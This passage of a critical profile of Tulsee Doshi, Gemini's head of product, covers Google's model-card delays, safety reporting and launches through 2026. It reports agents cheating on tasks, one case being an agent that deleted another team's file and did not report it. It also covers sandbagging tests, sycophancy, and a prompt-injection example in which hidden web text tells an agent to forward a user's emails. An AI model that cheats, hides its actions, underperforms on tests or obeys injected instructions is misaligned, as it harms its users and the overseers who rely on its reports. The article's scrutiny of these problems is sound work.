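This remedy has a well-known problem, which Mitchell had raised on Doshi's podcast. People tend to believe an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, and a doctor who routinely accepts the machine's suggestion adds little protection. Doshi did not discuss this problem in the interview, but she suggested other safeguards, such as using simpler models that people can understand and letting users report mistakes.

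On regulation, she thought standards would succeed only if governments, policymakers, academics and companies wrote them together. Governments alone might not understand the technology, and companies alone might put their own goals first. Her position is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a Google employee because it guarantees companies a role in writing the standards. She didn't address the hardest question, which is who should decide when the parties disagree.

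In 2022, Doshi said human-level AI, if it ever arrived, was "still very very far away", and she called creative problem-solving "a uniquely human behavior". Her picture of daily life in 2030 was modest, with fitness trackers, a self-driving car and a bot that could book a table for dinner. By May 2026 Google was announcing personal AI agents, code generators and a model that generates physically accurate video, much of it running on Gemini 3.5, according to Fast Company Middle East's *An interview with Google DeepMind product VP Tulsee Doshi* (2026).

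Lemonade's interviewer asked some hard questions, including whether AI would serve only "the billionaire class", but none about claims videos or face recognition. Companies seldom use their own blogs and podcasts to challenge a guest, especially one who advises them. The only question about insurance invited Doshi to name "optimistic and inspiring" uses of AI, and she picked a Lemonade project to insure farming communities.

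The same caution applies to her December 2023 appearance on People of AI, Google's own podcast. According to the published summary, the episode covers her career story and advice on building AI principles into products. The summary also recommends Google's Responsible AI Toolkit for TensorFlow.

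## Leading product for the Gemini models

In Responsible AI, Doshi's group mostly had to persuade other teams to take its advice. As head of product for Gemini, she can include safety and fairness in her own product's plans from the start. The job also made her much more visible. Since 2025 she has announced models, discussed them on podcasts and explained to a reporter why Google released one so early.

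### What a product manager decides about a model

Doshi's product choices mostly concern what a model should be able to do, how it should behave and which improvements come first, since a model has no screen to design as an app does.

Doshi described on the podcast Intelligent Machines how Google builds a model. She divided the work into three stages, according to *Google’s Multi-Layered Approach to AI Safety*, an undated summary that the show's publisher, TWiT, made with AI and then edited. In pre-training, developers use huge datasets and a lot of computing power to make a base model. In post-training, they refine it for quality, accuracy and safety. In the last stage, when somebody uses the model, techniques such as Deep Think, a mode for deeper reasoning, can improve an answer while the model is producing it.

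Product decisions matter a lot in post-training. Doshi told Fast Company Middle East in May 2026 that results at this stage depend on the quality of the data and "what kind of rubrics", or scoring guides, the team applies to it. If a user asks for help with a contract, for example, somebody has to decide whether the best answer drafts the clause, explains the risks or recommends a lawyer, and the model then learns from that decision repeatedly.

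Doshi said Google was applying what it had learned from decades of ranking web pages by quality. The interviewer had asked whether Google had an advantage over its rivals, so her answer was partly a sales pitch. Ranking pages and grading a model's answers are related skills, but she gave no evidence that being good at ranking had made Google better at grading.

Users also change the team's plans, and Doshi gave AI Inside two examples in January 2026. People wanted to edit images from Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, in separate layers, as in Photoshop, so the team began working on that. Deep Think, whose obvious use was academic research, turned out to be unexpectedly good at creative writing, though it's unclear whether the team went on to train it for fiction or just noticed that it worked.

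Doshi said on Intelligent Machines that Google checks every new Gemini model for bias, harmful content, privacy problems and security weaknesses. But there is no public account of who makes the final decision to release a model, or of whether she could stop a launch.

### Gemini 2.5 and its missing model card

Google released Doshi's product, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March 2025 without a model card. Three years earlier, she had described a plan to produce these cards more automatically across Google.

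*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report would cover safety tests, important limitations, social risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met the White House threshold, since Google advertised that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

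Doshi told TechCrunch that Google was still working out how best to release such models and get useful feedback, as Techsoma reported that April. Getting feedback is a good reason to let people try a model early, but it doesn't explain why Google delayed the safety results. Google said it had tested the model before release, so it had results to publish. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that more documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published a model card. Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI.

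Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had done its tests first, though the public didn't have the evidence. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued more convincingly that if Google couldn't keep even these voluntary commitments, it was releasing models too quickly.

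Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Bankston called it "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google either hadn't finished testing or had a new policy of withholding results until it released a model to everyone.

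Google's statements fit the second explanation better. It called the accusation of broken promises "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version. The dispute therefore depends on whether 2.5 Pro, which Google called a "preview", counts as a public release. The critics have the stronger case, because Google was already offering it widely to American college students. Some rivals had done no better. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks late, and critics also found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin.

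Google also said it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out later versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Google has published more since then. It issued a separate report for Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could help cause severe harm without added protections. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from that October, has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model detects tests and deliberately underperforms. Smaller updates get much less documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card, came out in the same month as the model but refers readers to the previous version's card for training data, safety policies and test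 methods.

### From I/O 2025 to Gemini 3.5

Doshi and Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Gemini's developer tools, gave a joint interview at I/O on 20 May 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Google IO 2025* (2025), the launches included a new 2.5 Flash and an improved 2.5 Pro with Deep Think. (Flash models are Gemini's faster, cheaper tier, and Pro models are larger.) Doshi's main point was that Google was now reaching people who don't use the Gemini app by putting its models in Search, which she said a couple of billion people use.

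Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. Doshi wrote the launch post for its smaller version, Gemini 3 Flash, on 17 December, according to eWeek's *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported her saying that Google had designed the model to remove nearly all the usual lag, and that it could search thousands of documents or video archives.

Google began its next generation with the smaller model, 3.5 Flash, which it introduced at I/O in May 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.5* says Flash beat the older and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult coding and agent tests. Google said the larger 3.5 Pro would follow "next month". Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* reports that it had still not arrived on 2 September, although Google had released three more Flash models since late July. Doshi leads the roadmap, so the delay fell within her area, but the cause isn't public and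 could have been a technical problem that no product manager could have fixed.

### Refusals, flattery and a slide deck

Spark, Google's personal AI agent, also runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions for its user, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat.

That month, Doshi told Fast Company Middle East that Google had added tests for agent safety and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. She also said that a model's responses to a sensitive question can range from declining to answer, to answering "in a nuanced way", to going too far. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, a refusal leaves that person at risk. A good answer names the combinations to avoid, while a bad one explains how to produce as much gas as possible.

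Sullivan, the interviewer, said he found it reassuring when an agent chose not to answer. Doshi replied by talking about the model's persona, which she said would evolve with feedback on what "folks resonate with". This is in tension with her concern about sycophancy, because people often like being flattered, and a team that follows users' reactions too closely may train the model to please them. She didn't explain how Google separates useful feedback from feedback that rewards flattery.

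The team also has to decide when an agent should stop and ask the user a question. If it asks too rarely, it may send the wrong email or buy the wrong ticket, but constant questions would make it useless. Doshi said only that Google was thinking about how agents should clarify requests and what limits their actions need. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a safeguard for businesses that use the model to operate a browser, phone or computer, which requires the user's explicit confirmation for certain actions. Businesses choose whether to turn it on, so some of the responsibility passes to them.

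Doshi described using Spark herself when Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, asked her for an update on how 3.5 Flash was performing. She had Spark collect the figures and make a slide deck, then checked all the numbers by hand and found them correct. She said that after doing this a few times, "you start building trust".

Checking was sensible, but a few good decks are weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If one deck in twenty contained a wrong number, three in a row would still be clean about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). She would then relax just before the errors started to appear. People often trust automated systems too much, and here the problem affects someone who knows the model better than almost any customer. She would have to keep checking occasionally long after she had come to trust the tool.

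She was more cautious about how quickly businesses would benefit. She said people were spending the summer of 2026 learning to use these tools, and at first they might work faster without them. She expected the real change in companies to come after that.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash and two kinds of safety test

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026). Doshi wrote the announcement with Raluca Ada Popa, the security lead for Gemini, as Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* reported. They explained that the model improved because it "works harder". It takes extra reasoning steps and uses its tools repeatedly on difficult tasks. A second version, Flash Cyber, finds and repairs security flaws. It has looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, so Google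 offers it only to approved defenders.

In Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Doshi and Popa also claimed a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, citing measurements by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads. A resistant agent would ignore, for example, invisible text on a web page instructing it to forward its user's emails.

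On 1 December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs in one test, the worst result in that test. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the measure as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

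This doesn't contradict the claim about prompt injection, which involves an outside attacker. The cheating test involves only a user who wants a job done. A model can ignore an attacker's hidden instructions and still take dishonest shortcuts on its user's task. Gray Swan measures the two separately, and Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection.

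The result is much harder to reconcile with another claim in the announcement, where Doshi and Popa wrote that 3.8 Flash had "the dependability required for critical enterprise autonomy". They supported this with its scores on financial and legal tasks. Those scores measure how well a model does professional work, but a company that leaves an agent unsupervised also needs to know whether it will delete other people's files.

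The rate in everyday use could be quite different from 62.8%, because Gray Swan built its scenarios to detect cheating. Faisal also notes that the margins of error are wide. But even if the measured rate were fifteen points lower, 3.8 Flash would still be far above Google's Gemini 4 models, which cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Google cited Gray Swan's measurements at the launch, so it can't easily dismiss the company's methods.

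Faisal's article includes no reply from Google, and nothing connects the result to a decision by Doshi. A large organisation trained the model, and Gray Swan published the figure three months after she signed the post. It is fair to hold her to the post's claim about dependability, but not to blame her for the model's behaviour.

The model card also reports a smaller problem in Google's automated safety tests. The rate of violations in the multilingual tests was 5.4 percentage points higher than for 3.7 Flash, while the rate on the main text test was 0.4 points lower. Google DeepMind calls the multilingual change slight, and says that manual review found the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Without the starting rate, readers can't judge how serious the increase is, and the launch announcement doesn't mention it. Doshi had spent years building tools to find weaknesses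 that affect only some groups, and on Intelligent Machines she had spoken of making Gemini serve people who don't speak English.

Google's assessment of extreme risks also relied on the earlier model. Google had found that 3.7 Flash did not reach any of the framework's danger levels, and it judged that 3.8 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities" in the relevant areas. Cybersecurity is one of those areas, yet Doshi and Popa credited cybersecurity training with helping to produce "significant" gains in coding and reasoning. Both statements could be true, since a model can get better at programming without becoming more useful to attackers, but the card gives no cybersecurity scores that would let an outsider check.

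### After the August 2026 reorganisation

By the time 3.8 Flash launched, Google DeepMind had a new leader. In August 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day management of the laboratory and become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge. His responsibilities include Gemini model development, research on the most advanced AI, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

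Neither message mentions Doshi, but she seems to have kept her job. Help Net Security used her usual title in September, and Google kept it on her author page. It isn't public whether she reports directly to Kavukcuoglu or to someone below him.

Doshi does not appear to have taken a public part in the Gemini 4 launches. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Gray Swan's tracker lists three more Gemini 4 models in November, but late that month her author page still featured the announcement of Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is weak evidence that her role had shrunk, because a head of product can work on a launch without announcing it.
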